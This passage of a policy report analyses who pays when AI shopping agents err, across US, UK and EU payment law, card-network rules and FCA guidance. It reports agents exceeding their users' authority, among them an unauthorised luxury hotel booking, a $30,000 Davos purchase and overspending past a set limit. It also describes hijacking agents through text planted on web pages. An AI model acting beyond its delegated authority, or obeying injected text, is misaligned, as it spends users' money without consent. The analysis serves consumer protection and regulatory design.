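Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, defines authority more broadly. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a card is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Actual authority is what the buyer told the agent it could do. Implied authority covers what the task plainly requires, such as paying for delivery. Apparent authority arises when the buyer's conduct leads others to believe the agent has permission, so it can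 bind a buyer who never gave it.

State law decides whether apparent authority exists. In a case published by FindLaw, an employee named Moore charged purchases to her employer's American Express card. Everyone agreed that she had no actual or implied authority, so the question was whether she had apparent authority.

Agents will also raise the question of whether the customer authorised a purchase. Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents* reports that Ilan Zerbib, a startup founder, asked his agent to help find a nice hotel in Tokyo, and it booked three nights at a luxury property without his permission. The agent had no actual authority to book, but an agent with access to a saved card looks like an authorised user, and the issuer could argue that its customer had created that impression.

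The $189 purchase is simpler. Under the commentary on Regulation Z, if someone with permission to use a card exceeds that permission, the cardholder is liable until they notify the issuer. A buyer whose agent exceeds its permission should therefore notify the issuer as well as switch off the agent.

Credit cards protect buyers better than debit cards mainly because the buyer can dispute the goods as well as the payment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a billing error includes any charge for goods that the consumer "or the consumer's designee" did not accept, or that did not arrive as agreed. According to the CFPB, the buyer does not have to contact the shop first. A buyer cheated by a fake shop therefore gets a credit from the issuer, and if the shop has vanished, its bank normally takes the loss.

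The wired pair is harder to dispute, because the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered. The buyer would have to argue that they never accepted the goods. The shop might reply that the agent was the buyer's designee and accepted them when it placed the order. That reply seems weak, because under US sales law a buyer accepts goods after a reasonable chance to inspect them, and the agent never saw the parcel. But sales law generally lets a buyer reject goods only if they differ from the contract, and these match it, so strictly the shop should win.

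Buyers who simply dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to describe it as a failure of acceptance or delivery, according to a June 2026 law-firm analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal articles. In practice the merchant bears the loss, and a merchant with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose its payment processing. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* says that a merchant can resist a claim of unauthorised use with good evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment, but that it is unclear what will count as good evidence when software placed the order.

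If cardholders have a claim against the shop, Regulation Z also lets them raise it against the card issuer. They must first try to settle with the shop, the purchase must exceed $50, and it must have taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law decides where an online purchase took place. This right helps a buyer whose headphones are faulty, but not the buyer of the wired pair, who has no good claim against the shop.

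A cardholder is liable for at most $50 of a thief's purchases. Under the commentary, the cardholder owes nothing for internet orders that someone placed without authority using only the card's number and printed details.

The two regulations may treat a hijacked agent differently. Suppose an attacker plants text on a web page that makes the agent buy something for the attacker, without stealing the card. Regulation E's commentary on fraud covers someone who obtained the means of access from the consumer by fraud. Regulation Z's commentary also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud, which fits the attacker fairly well. A credit card holder therefore has a better argument for a refund than a debit card holder.

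### Business payments in the United States

Regulation E protects only individuals' personal accounts. The $50 cap on liability for unauthorized credit card charges applies to companies too, though an issuer and a firm with ten or more employee cards can agree on different terms.

Wires and other business transfers sent by a firm's agent fall under article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in nearly the same form. The bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a digital signature on each payment order. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, an order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

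Suppose a thief copies the signing key from a firm's agent and uses it to wire $40,000 abroad. If the bank verified the signature as agreed, the firm bears the loss. The firm can avoid this only by proving that the thief was not someone it had trusted with such payments, did not get into its systems, and did not obtain the key from a source it controlled. It cannot prove this if its own agent leaked the key.

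The firm is in a worse position when its agent overspends or chooses badly, because the agent had authority and the bank followed instructions. Article 4A has no equivalent of the consumer's right to dispute goods. A firm that lets an agent make transfers therefore depends much more than a consumer does on the limits it sets and its contract with the agent provider.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

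Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the way agreed with the bank. If the payer did not consent, the bank normally has to refund the money by the end of the next business day. The bank also has to prove that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that someone used the card is not always enough. EU law is very similar because the UK rules implemented an EU directive.

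A badly chosen purchase usually counts as authorised because consent here means consent to the payment. A buyer who scans a fingerprint to pay £141 to a named shop has consented to that payment, even if the headphones turn out to be wired instead of wireless.

Liability for the £189 charge, which exceeded the buyer's £150 limit, depends on whether the bank knew about the limit. If the bank had received it, for instance in a mandate, the charge falls outside the buyer's consent and the bank should refund it. If the buyer told only the agent, the bank can argue that the buyer consented to whatever the agent paid with that credential. The UK has no specific guidance on who is liable when an agent starts a payment. Solicitors Journal lists over-ordering, paying the wrong merchant and misreading instructions among the uncertain cases, and suggests that contracts should define when an agent acts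 "on behalf of" the consumer.

The buyer may have another way to recover the £189. UK and EU law allow a refund of a card payment if the buyer's authorisation did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than the buyer could reasonably have expected. The buyer has eight weeks to ask for it. The usual examples are hotel and car-hire bills, but the wording also seems to cover a purchase by an agent with a price ceiling.

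British and EU buyers could also return the wired pair. Unlike Americans, they have a right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery for any reason, so an agent's poor choice usually costs them only the return postage. Earphones can be an exception once unsealed, for hygiene reasons. The right does not cover flights or hotel bookings for particular dates, so an agent that books the wrong trip can cost its user far more than one that buys the wrong headphones.

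Buyers can dispute a card payment to a fake shop through a chargeback. For goods bought with a UK credit card and priced above £100 and up to £30,000, the card issuer is also jointly liable by law if the seller breaks the contract. This protection depends on a direct link between buyer and seller, so buyers could lose it if the agent provider bought the goods itself and resold them.

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of scams paid by bank transfer. The rule is written for cases where the scammer deceived the customer, so it is unclear how it applies if only the agent was fooled into paying the fake shop.

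UK and EU law differ most when a thief makes the payment. In the UK, a buyer who has not acted fraudulently owes nothing for unauthorised card use in most online purchases. In the EU, the buyer can owe up to €50, or the whole amount if they were grossly negligent with the card or login. A bank could argue that giving a password to an unknown agent is gross negligence.

| What happened | US debit card | US credit card | UK card | Where the EU differs |
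|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent paid 189 against a limit of 150 | Buyer | Buyer | Issuer if it knew the limit, otherwise probably buyer | Little difference |
| Agent bought a wired pair | Buyer, unless the shop takes it back | Buyer by law, often the shop in practice | Buyer pays return postage | Little difference |
| Fake shop | Buyer by law, usually the shop's bank through a chargeback | Shop's bank | Shop's bank, or issuer for larger credit card purchases | Rights against the issuer vary by country |
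| Thief | Buyer up to $50 or $500, more after 60 days | Buyer up to $50, often nothing | Buyer owes nothing in most online purchases | Buyer up to €50, or everything if grossly negligent |

If the agent pays in stablecoins from the buyer's own wallet, the buyer normally bears all four losses unless the seller agrees to a refund or the buyer can recover the money from the provider.

### Claims against the agent provider

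The table leaves out the company that built the agent because payment law divides losses only among the buyer, the banks and the shop. A buyer left with the loss can still make a separate claim against that company, usually for breach of contract or for going beyond the authority the buyer gave.

Liability for an agent's mistaken purchase is the least settled part of the law, according to the law-firm analysis on Mondaq. The outcome will depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In the analysis's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every preference the user selected but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the provider could reply that the user never asked for a longer connection.

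This kind of disagreement has already arisen over much larger sums. CBS News reports that the founder Sebastian Heyneman told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. The head of Tasklet, the company behind the agent, said that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. In a lawsuit, the provider would probably make that argument first.

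Contracts often make these claims difficult. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Consumer software agreements commonly exclude indirect losses and cap liability for other losses at a small sum. A $100 cap would leave the buyer $41 short on a pair of headphones and $29,900 short on a trip to Davos. British consumers have more protection because companies must provide services with reasonable care and skill and cannot exclude that duty in their terms.

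Some US officials doubt that such terms will protect AI providers. In November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The attorney was speaking at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned payments company. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) appears to cover the same remarks and describes the speaker as a top state enforcement attorney. The attorney warned that an agent's terms of service might not fully protect its makers and mentioned product liability as a possible basis for consumer lawsuits.

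These remarks show how one enforcer thinks, but they don't bind courts. Product liability law is also poorly suited to these cases, because US courts usually reject such claims when a defective product has caused only financial loss. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly include software, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not money spent on a mistaken purchase. Contract and consumer protection law look like better ways to recover the money.

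Katie Haun, a venture investor and former federal prosecutor, expects courts to settle liability case by case, with the user's intent as the main question. That may work for a $30,000 fee, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $141. For ordinary purchases, who refunds the buyer first matters more than who a court would eventually hold responsible.

### American Express's promise

American Express has offered to be that party. On 14 April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, a commitment to protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error. Under American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, a claim would have to meet these conditions:

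- The card is a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- The agent sent American Express a statement of what the cardholder wanted, which the cardholder had authenticated.
- The purchase differs from that statement.
- The cardholder has first tried to return the goods, where possible.

American Express's protection would cover the full price and other reasonable charges that follow directly from the error. The company may reject fraudulent claims and claims where the request was subjective or impossible to verify. It gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It can also change the terms at any time.

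Shops would benefit too. Mușat (2026), in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*, reports that merchants will not face chargebacks for an agent's error in a properly authenticated purchase, which would protect the shop that correctly shipped the wired pair. Mușat also reports that American Express will treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud.

The protection had not started by October 2026, and American Express said full terms would follow. That month it published Intent Intelligence, the system for recording what the cardholder wants. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the system had no live integrations yet. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the cardholder approves instructions such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the system then issues a payment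 credential limited to those terms.

The promise may cover only a fairly narrow range of errors. Hannah Bozian, an American Express executive, gave the example of a cardholder who asks for white Nike shoes in size 9 while the agent sends the order to Adidas. Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) reports that the new system would block that order before payment. If the system works, it will also block the $189 charge. The promise also excludes subjective requests, so it wouldn't cover headphones that turn out not to be "good for running". That leaves mostly errors in specific details that the payment system doesn't check, such as black shoes instead of white or wired headphones instead of wireless. The promise probably wouldn't cover Zerbib's hotel at all, because he never authenticated an instruction to book.

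Even so, this is the clearest commitment by an issuer to pay for an agent's mistakes. It may cost American Express little for now, since the company says it has not seen disputes rise because of agents. Laurence Booth, who worked there for 16 years and now runs the payments group Trust Payments, welcomed the commitment but said working out what a customer wanted remains one of the industry's hardest problems.

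### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply?

One common approach in legal theory, associated with Guido Calabresi, is to place a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent such losses.

The agent provider could most easily have prevented the $189 charge, because software outside the model can compare a price with a limit at almost no cost. The buyer could have set a limit on the card, but not every wallet offers preset budgets yet, and a buyer who has clearly said "under $150" has done about as much as one can reasonably expect.

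The provider is also the best candidate to cover the losses from most purchases of the wrong product model, because it can fix such errors for every buyer. Suppose a provider's agents make a million purchases a year, 1% are the wrong model, and each mistake costs the buyer an unrefunded $20. Buyers lose $200,000 a year. A $50,000 improvement that halved the errors would save them $100,000, but that is only 10 cents per purchase, so no single buyer has much reason to demand it. A provider that had to refund the losses would make the improvement. One that did not might still make it to keep its customers, but customers are poor judges of an agent's quality. Participants in Project Deal, for example, did not notice when a weaker agent was bargaining for them.

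Buyers can prevent errors caused by vague requests more easily than providers can. A few extra words can rule out wired headphones, but a provider cannot guess every preference. Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*, reports the view of Nirav Kamdar, the chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, from a conference in India. Kamdar said the customer could be responsible for failing to specify intent or safeguards, while the regulated company responsible for the agent could bear the loss if the agent went outside clear instructions.

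This is a sensible starting point, but it could excuse providers too easily. They sell agents partly on the promise that a short request is enough. Users rarely think to specify that a flight connection must be long enough to catch, and an agent that books one that is too short has made a mistake that a competent human assistant would not. A fairer test would be whether a careful person given the same request would have made the same purchase.

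Shops can do little to prevent these errors because they don't see the request. They should pay when they send the wrong goods or mislead the agent with a false listing. But US credit card disputes can make shops pay for an agent's poor choices anyway, which gives them another reason to block agents.

Issuers see even less than shops, but they are good at spotting stolen credentials, so it makes sense for them to bear most of the $900 the thief took. If the thief got the credentials from the provider's own systems, the provider should reimburse the issuer. The fake shop's bank could have checked its customer before letting it accept cards, and chargebacks already put much of that loss on that bank. If issuers also had to cover losses from agents' mistakes, with no way to recover the money, they would have good reason to stop customers from using their cards with agents.

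Making providers pay has drawbacks too. Some buyers would blame the agent for a purchase they regretted, though American Express's requirement to return the goods first addresses this well, because the buyer can't keep both the goods and the money. Providers might ask for approval more often than is useful, and small providers might not survive a large error. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home has no provider to claim from, so they would bear the loss unless the shop or the card's ordinary protections covered it.

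Any rule about who pays will work only if somebody can prove what happened. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that in many disputes, who pays will depend on who can prove their account. The provider usually holds most of the evidence, so if the buyer had to prove the agent's error, a provider with poor logs would be safer from liability than one with good logs. It would be better to presume that the buyer is right about a clear limit unless the provider has records that show otherwise.

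For small purchases, the most practical option is probably for the issuer to refund the buyer and then recover the money from the provider. Issuers already handle disputes in bulk, and buyers know how to reach them. But an issuer usually has no contract with the provider, so it has no easy way to recover the money unless a card network's rules or a new law provides one.

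## What rules have card networks and standards bodies set?

A card issuer that refunds a buyer for an agent's mistake can recover the money from the agent provider only if a contract or a law entitles it to. Card networks are well placed to write that contract, because the banks that issue and accept their cards already follow their rules. Visa added rules for AI agents in April 2026, and Mastercard sets conditions through a programme that agents must join. Neither has publicly committed to making providers pay when an agent buys the wrong thing.

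### How a private rulebook binds

Visa's rulebook governs its clients, which are financial institutions, and refers shops to their agreements with their banks for further requirements. The shop that sells the headphones follows Visa's rules because it promised its bank that it would. Mastercard's rulebook (2026) similarly opens with a chapter on licences and participation.

If a shop breaks a rule, for example by storing customers' card security codes, Visa can charge the shop's bank, which normally passes the charge on to the shop. If the shop carries on, the bank can stop processing its payments. Networks can also withhold benefits. Visa (2026) has warned that payments with poor-quality data will not qualify for one of its fee programmes and may face "compliance enforcement".

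A card network's strongest tool is probably its power to decide who bears a loss. In October 2015 the networks changed their US rules so that the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in shops fell on whichever side, issuer or shop, had not adopted chip cards. No law required shops to buy chip readers, but many did to avoid the fraud losses. A network could put similar pressure on agent providers by making them liable for purchases that exceed a buyer's stated limit.

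The buyer has no contract with the network. Anyone who suspects a breach can send Visa an inquiry form, but a buyer who wants money back has to go through the issuer.

### Visa's rules for agents

Visa released its framework on 18 April, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. Mondaq summarises what an agent provider has to do:

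- Register with Visa.
- Verify and authenticate the buyer's instruction.
- Enforce controls that match what the buyer delegated.
- Keep records, including the details of each transaction.

FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that the provider must also use the payment token issued for the agent and verify identity as Visa's technical specifications prescribe. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which builds web agents, says the rules require order confirmations to last 120 days. It also quotes a clause that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

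If a buyer sets a $150 limit for headphones and the agent pays $189, the provider has probably broken its duty to enforce the limit, and Visa could penalise it. But the buyer is responsible for the purchase as if they had placed the order, and neither Mondaq nor TinyFish mentions any refund, so the buyer could still have to pay the $189.

Under the clause, buyers can still dispute goods that never arrive, as they could if they had placed the order themselves, and the legal caps on losses from theft still apply. But buyers can no longer argue that the agent made the choice instead of them.

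The 120-day period for keeping records may be too short for some purchases. Visa generally gives cardholders 120 days to dispute a payment, but for goods or services due later, those days start on the expected delivery date. If the provider counts its 120 days from the order, it could delete the confirmation of a holiday booked in January before the buyer travels in August and finds that the agent chose the wrong hotel.

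Visa's systems enforce some of these conditions automatically. According to Visa, a provider needs its approval to move from a test system to certification, and again to handle real payments. The provider's entry in Visa's agent registry lets Visa check the agent's signatures whenever the agent requests payment credentials. If a buyer's passkey (a login tied to their device) cannot be set up, the provider must not create a purchase instruction for that buyer unless Visa has approved an exception.

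Software can check a registration, a signature or a passkey every time. Visa would find it much harder to tell whether a provider's controls match what the buyer meant, or whether the provider's records are complete, because it would have to inspect the provider or wait for complaints.

Smaller providers can connect through an "agent enabler", a company that deals with Visa on behalf of several of them. This makes joining easier, but Visa then depends on the enabler to manage those providers.

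### Where older card rules fit badly

Card rules have long distinguished cardholder-initiated payments, which happen while the customer is taking part, from merchant-initiated payments, which happen later under an earlier agreement, as with a gym membership. FBT Gibbons argues that an agent's purchase fits neither category. A cardholder-initiated payment is designed for a customer who is there to answer a security check. A merchant-initiated payment has to refer back to an earlier payment that the customer authenticated, but an agent may choose a shop the buyer has never used.

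When an agent makes a purchase, the card issuer's software may receive a request from a data centre, with no typing or screen movements, and ask for a one-time code. An agent that cannot receive the code has to abandon the purchase, even if the buyer approved it in advance. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a partial remedy, in which agents' purchases carry their own identifiers so that banks can apply different risk rules to them.

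Dispute rules have changed less. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* found no reason code for agents' mistakes in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides, including Mastercard's May 2026 guide. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that Visa is developing rules for such disputes. For now, a buyer whose agent chose the wrong headphones has to use a category meant for something else, such as goods that were not as described.

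It is clearer who bears the loss in cases of fraud. Suresh explains in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that if the agent authenticates properly and the token is valid, the issuer generally carries the fraud risk, as with other authenticated token payments. Nobody has settled who pays when the agent misunderstands its instructions. Suresh leads agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, which argues for merchants' interests on this issue, but she is probably right that only the card networks can settle that question at scale.

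### Mastercard's programme

When Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025, it said agents would have to be registered and verified before they could pay. Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce* reports that Mastercard's later Acceptance Framework gives each agent a unique identity before it can use the network.

When FBT Gibbons compared the two networks after Visa's April change, Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents. A bank handling a dispute over an agent's payment can therefore apply a rule written for agents if the payment was made through Visa, but has to reason from rules for stored cards and authentication if it was made through Mastercard.

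Mastercard can probably change a programme faster than it can change a rulebook that thousands of banks follow, but buyers and small shops have more trouble finding out what a programme requires.

Both networks have little direct power over a provider that never registers. Its agent can still pay with a card the customer has saved at a shop, a practice Mastercard forbids only for providers in its programme. The network could only press the shop or the banks to stop such payments, and they may not know that an agent was involved.

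### Agentic Ready: a test of the payment system

Visa launched Agentic Ready in Europe in March 2026 to help issuers prepare for payments by agents. Issuers use live cards and real merchants to test enrolling a card, replacing its number with a token, authenticating the buyer, and approving the payment. They also look for gaps in their own systems.

When Visa (2026) extended the programme on 29 April, it reported more than 20 partners in the UK and Europe and more than 85 in Asia Pacific and Latin America. Canada, the Middle East, Africa and the rest of Europe followed in May.

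The published results are limited. Santander, a Spanish bank, had an agent buy a book without manual input from the customer during the purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments*. On 2 July Visa (2026) announced that agents had bought from independent shops, including the travel site lastminute.com and the retailer Frasers. Lastminute.com's chief executive, Alessandro Petazzi, said it was "early days". Visa listed 31 card issuers that had completed such purchases, each secured with a passkey.

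Visa did not report the number of purchases or the rates of error, fraud or dispute. A common rule of thumb is that if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. If each of the 31 issuers had completed one purchase without a problem, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% would take about 300 purchases without a failure.

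Even 300 successes would show only that the payments worked. An issuer can confirm that a token passed through its systems correctly, but it doesn't know whether the customer wanted that particular book. Agentic Ready is therefore useful practice for banks but weak evidence that agents buy what people ask for. Visa has published no pass mark and has not said whether any bank failed.

### Standards that nobody has to follow yet

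The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is working on standards that could apply across networks. On 28 April FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that two groups would do the work:

| Working group | Task | Chairs | Starting material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Authentication | How a user lets an agent sign in and act for them | CVS Health, Google, OpenAI (vice-chairs: Amazon, Google, Okta) | None announced |
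| Payments | How an agent pays within limits the user set | Mastercard, Visa | Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, both for signed mandates |

PPC Land (2026) describes both groups as new, but the alliance itself uses that word only for the first.

Amazon is one of the vice-chairs, though it blocks other companies' agents from its own shop. A standard way for agents to sign in without holding the user's password could address one of its complaints about Meta's Muse, and might leave it with fewer security reasons to keep such agents out.

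The fees favour large companies. According to PPC Land, only members that pay at least $30,250 a year can chair a group. An organisation with 100 employees or fewer can join for $3,250 and help write the specifications. Some consumer groups could afford that, but all the chairs and vice-chairs named so far come from merchants, payment processors or software companies.

After seven months, the groups have not finished a standard. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the specifications as still in development, and the alliance gave no timetable when it announced them.

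EMVCo, which the major card networks own jointly, maintains the technical specifications for chip cards and for much of online card security. On 1 September, EMVCo (2026) published a draft proposing "Intent Services", a shared record of what a buyer has allowed an agent to do. Banks and shops with permission could consult and update the record before, during and after a purchase.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* illustrates the idea with a buyer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the agent spends $70, $90 and $80, and then tries to spend $75, the total would be $315. But each shop sees only its own sale, and if the buyer uses two cards, neither issuer sees the whole total. A shared record could show that only $60 remains.

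Such a record would also reveal much about people's shopping, so it matters who runs it and who may read it. Comments on the draft closed on 30 September. EMVCo may later add a common way to identify agents and mark their payments.

No bank or shop has to use Intent Services, as PYMNTS points out. A technical standard becomes binding when a card network writes it into its rules or makes those who ignore it bear more of the losses, as happened with chip cards. Visa and Mastercard chair FIDO's payments group and are among EMVCo's owners, so they could make a standard binding fairly quickly if they agreed.

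### Competing shopping protocols

Agents and shops also need a common format for exchanging orders, and there are at least two. OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. In January 2026, Google published the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with Shopify, Etsy, Walmart, Target and other retailers.

ACP relies mainly on a restricted payment token, which works for one shop and one checkout up to a maximum amount. UCP can be combined with AP2, in which the buyer's permission includes a fingerprint of the shop's signed order. Suppose a buyer approves a $129 wireless pair, and a manipulated agent swaps it for a wired pair at the same price before paying. ACP's token would still cover the charge, but under AP2 the fingerprint would no longer match the order.

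Shops may not have to choose between the two protocols. In April Visa announced Intelligent Commerce Connect, which lets shops accept payments that agents start through either one or through Visa's own. The service began as a pilot, according to *Visa Unveils Agentic Commerce Platform for Merchants* (Nawrocki, 2026). It makes rival formats less of a burden, but the formats still produce different evidence, so a shop could have a signed order for one sale and only a token for the next.

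Networks outside the US are also writing rules. Adams, in *Visa expands agentic commerce; Revolut battles Italian regulators*, reports that UnionPay, China's largest card network, has released a protocol for registering agents, identifying users and authorising payments, and has used it to book a taxi in Hong Kong. UnionPay designed it to work with other protocols. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agents, sees a risk that having so many protocols will lead to fragmentation.

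### Should networks police the agents?

The best argument for letting card networks set these rules is that they can see fraud that others cannot. Visa works with 14,500 financial institutions and 150 million merchant locations, so it has a good chance of spotting a fake shop that takes small sums from customers of many different banks. It can also act in many countries at once and cut off a dishonest participant without waiting for a trial. Visa also moved faster than legislatures usually do, with rules for agents in force by April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI opened its first checkout to shoppers in September 2025.

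Networks also have good reason to fight fraud, because people who lose money to thieves may stop using their cards. Their interests match the buyer's less closely when an agent chooses badly. Visa earns about the same whether an agent buys wired headphones or wireless ones. Stricter checks stop some bad purchases but also slow down good ones, and the network earns fees on both.

Visa's rules also require providers to use Visa's own specifications and tokens. This has a sound security reason, since Visa can verify its own tokens, but it also means that Visa sets the rules, controls who can take part and supplies the required technology. FBT Gibbons expects that this will eventually raise the question under antitrust law of whether Visa is exercising market power.

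Courts can be slow to check that power. Constantine Cannon's *Payments News Update* (2026) reports that a New York case in which merchants sought damages from the card networks closed in April, after nearly 13 years. About 65 merchants had settled.

FBT Gibbons notes that the card networks' authentication and chargeback rules do not apply when an agent pays a website directly in stablecoins through x402. Mastercard (2026) is trying to extend its reach with Agent Pay for Machines, and is working with Coinbase, Stripe and others on "common rules". These may help with payments inside the programme, but an agent can still use a wallet to pay a seller outside it. If card rules become costly to follow, some sellers may prefer payments that nobody can reverse.

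The argument for self-regulation depends heavily on sanctions, but there is no public evidence that Visa or Mastercard has refused to register an agent provider, fined one or removed one. Mondaq mentions network fines as a risk but gives no example. The networks may have punished providers privately, or they may have had no reason to, since Visa's rules are less than eight months old.

The networks could make their case much stronger by publishing how many providers applied, how many they turned away and why. Suresh suggests scoring each agent on its return and chargeback rates, among other things. Worldpay would use such scores to help shops decide which agents to accept. If a network published them, buyers could also see which agents' purchases were returned most often.

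## What do governments and financial regulators require?

Public law also applies to companies that have no contract with a card network. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant law for banks, payment companies and shops, before AI agents could make payments. Since 2025, governments writing about agents have mostly explained how that law applies or asked whether to change it. The UK has published more detail on these questions than most countries.

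### Which companies need authorisation in the UK

A UK company needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) if its business includes an activity on a legal list, such as providing payment services, arranging credit or giving personal investment advice, whatever technology it uses. Regulators call the boundary of this list the perimeter. The Treasury and Parliament control the list, and the FCA can only recommend changes to it.

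The same agent can therefore be inside or outside the perimeter depending on what it does:

| What the agent does | Likely position of the agent provider |
|---|---|
| Compares headphones and recommends a pair | Outside financial regulation, though consumer law applies |
| Pays with a card token and never holds the money | Probably outside, because the law exempts technical services that support a payment without holding the funds |
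| Reads the buyer's bank balance | Inside, as an account information service |
| Starts a transfer from the buyer's bank account | Inside, as a payment initiation service |
| Holds the buyer's money | Inside |
| Recommends a credit card and helps the buyer apply | Possibly inside, as a credit broker |

Oddly, an agent that spends £141 by card may need no financial authorisation, while one that only reads a bank balance needs it.

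Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that the UK version of Meta's agent Muse can make online purchases, renew car insurance and chase refunds. Unlike the US version, it cannot see bank balances, investments or mortgage details. Meta wants to connect it to UK banks, but only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

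An update can also move an agent into regulated activity. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes an assistant that explains household spending and later starts to recommend credit products. Companies that connect to someone else's agent face the same problem, so the article suggests that their contracts say who may switch on new functions. A shop might let an agent check an order's status but want to assess a feature that requests refunds separately.

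### Duties that already bind UK financial firms

Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required regulated firms, including payment companies, to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This includes avoiding foreseeable harm, charging a fair price, helping customers understand what they are buying and supporting them afterwards.

A bank that launched its own shopping agent without an enforced spending limit would struggle to show that it had met the Consumer Duty. Researchers have already shown that agents overspend when the budget is only an instruction, so the bank could foresee that harm. A bank offering such an agent would also have to check that customers understood what they had delegated, and watch for signs that the agent was choosing badly for some of them. Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which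 can order compensation.

In a July 2026 review, Mills found that the Duty works well when AI supports human decisions. It is harder to apply when an agent makes thousands of small decisions, because one-off consent may not be enough and customers may lose money before they notice.

The Senior Managers Regime makes named people answerable for parts of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The same rules apply when the firm buys its AI from another company. In guidance of 24 November 2026, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, the FCA expects firms to show that they understand "the degree of autonomy those systems have" and can control the risks in real time.

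Mills expects the regime to keep working while a person makes the final decision with AI's help. Once the AI prepares actions for approval or acts alone, its opacity and gradual changes in its behaviour could leave the FCA unable to tell who was really responsible. Firms told him they wanted guidance on what counts as reasonable steps, and none wanted a different regime.

The regime has a larger gap that has little to do with AI. It covers banks, insurers and most investment and lending firms, but not companies authorised only to provide payments or issue electronic money. The UK government says nearly 1,200 firms are authorised or registered under the payment rules. Many of the companies that agents are likely to pay through therefore have no senior manager whom the FCA could hold personally responsible in this way.

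The FCA's other publications this autumn add no new duties. It released examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, and Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says that they create no new regulatory expectations. In one poor example, firms added controls only after deploying their AI. The November guidance, FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), also covers customers who use their own agents to deal with firms. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what its customer has allowed it to do and how that customer can get help. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, so a bank that refuses them would be following the guidance.

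### What the Mills Review recommended

Mills concluded that the UK's framework was sound and made seven recommendations for adapting it, three of which matter most for AI agents that make payments. The recommendations are not binding, but on 19 October the FCA said it was building six of them into its current work, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). For the seventh, a free public AI service to help people manage money, the FCA will build on existing projects.

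Mills recommends that the FCA review how people use general-purpose chatbots to manage their money and where the current rules leave gaps. The review would finish within three to six months, by January 2027. The FCA could then revise its guidance, ask the government to change what the FCA regulates, or leave the rules as they are. A middle option is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a particular activity under FCA rules without requiring every company that does it to seek full authorisation.

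Mills suggests that the FCA ask for stronger powers in the longer term, including the power to directly use the consumer law that the competition regulator enforces. The FCA is not doing so yet. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October that the priority was to use existing powers to the full, The Legal 500 reports. He accepted that the boundary for AI and advice may eventually have to move but called that a question for society and Parliament.

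Another recommendation is a trusted framework for agents in finance, which would set minimum conditions for identifying an agent, recording its permission and deciding who answers for it. Mills considered four ways to build one:

- a protocol that firms would have to follow when they build agents
- standards within Open Finance, the UK's plan to let people share data from all their financial accounts
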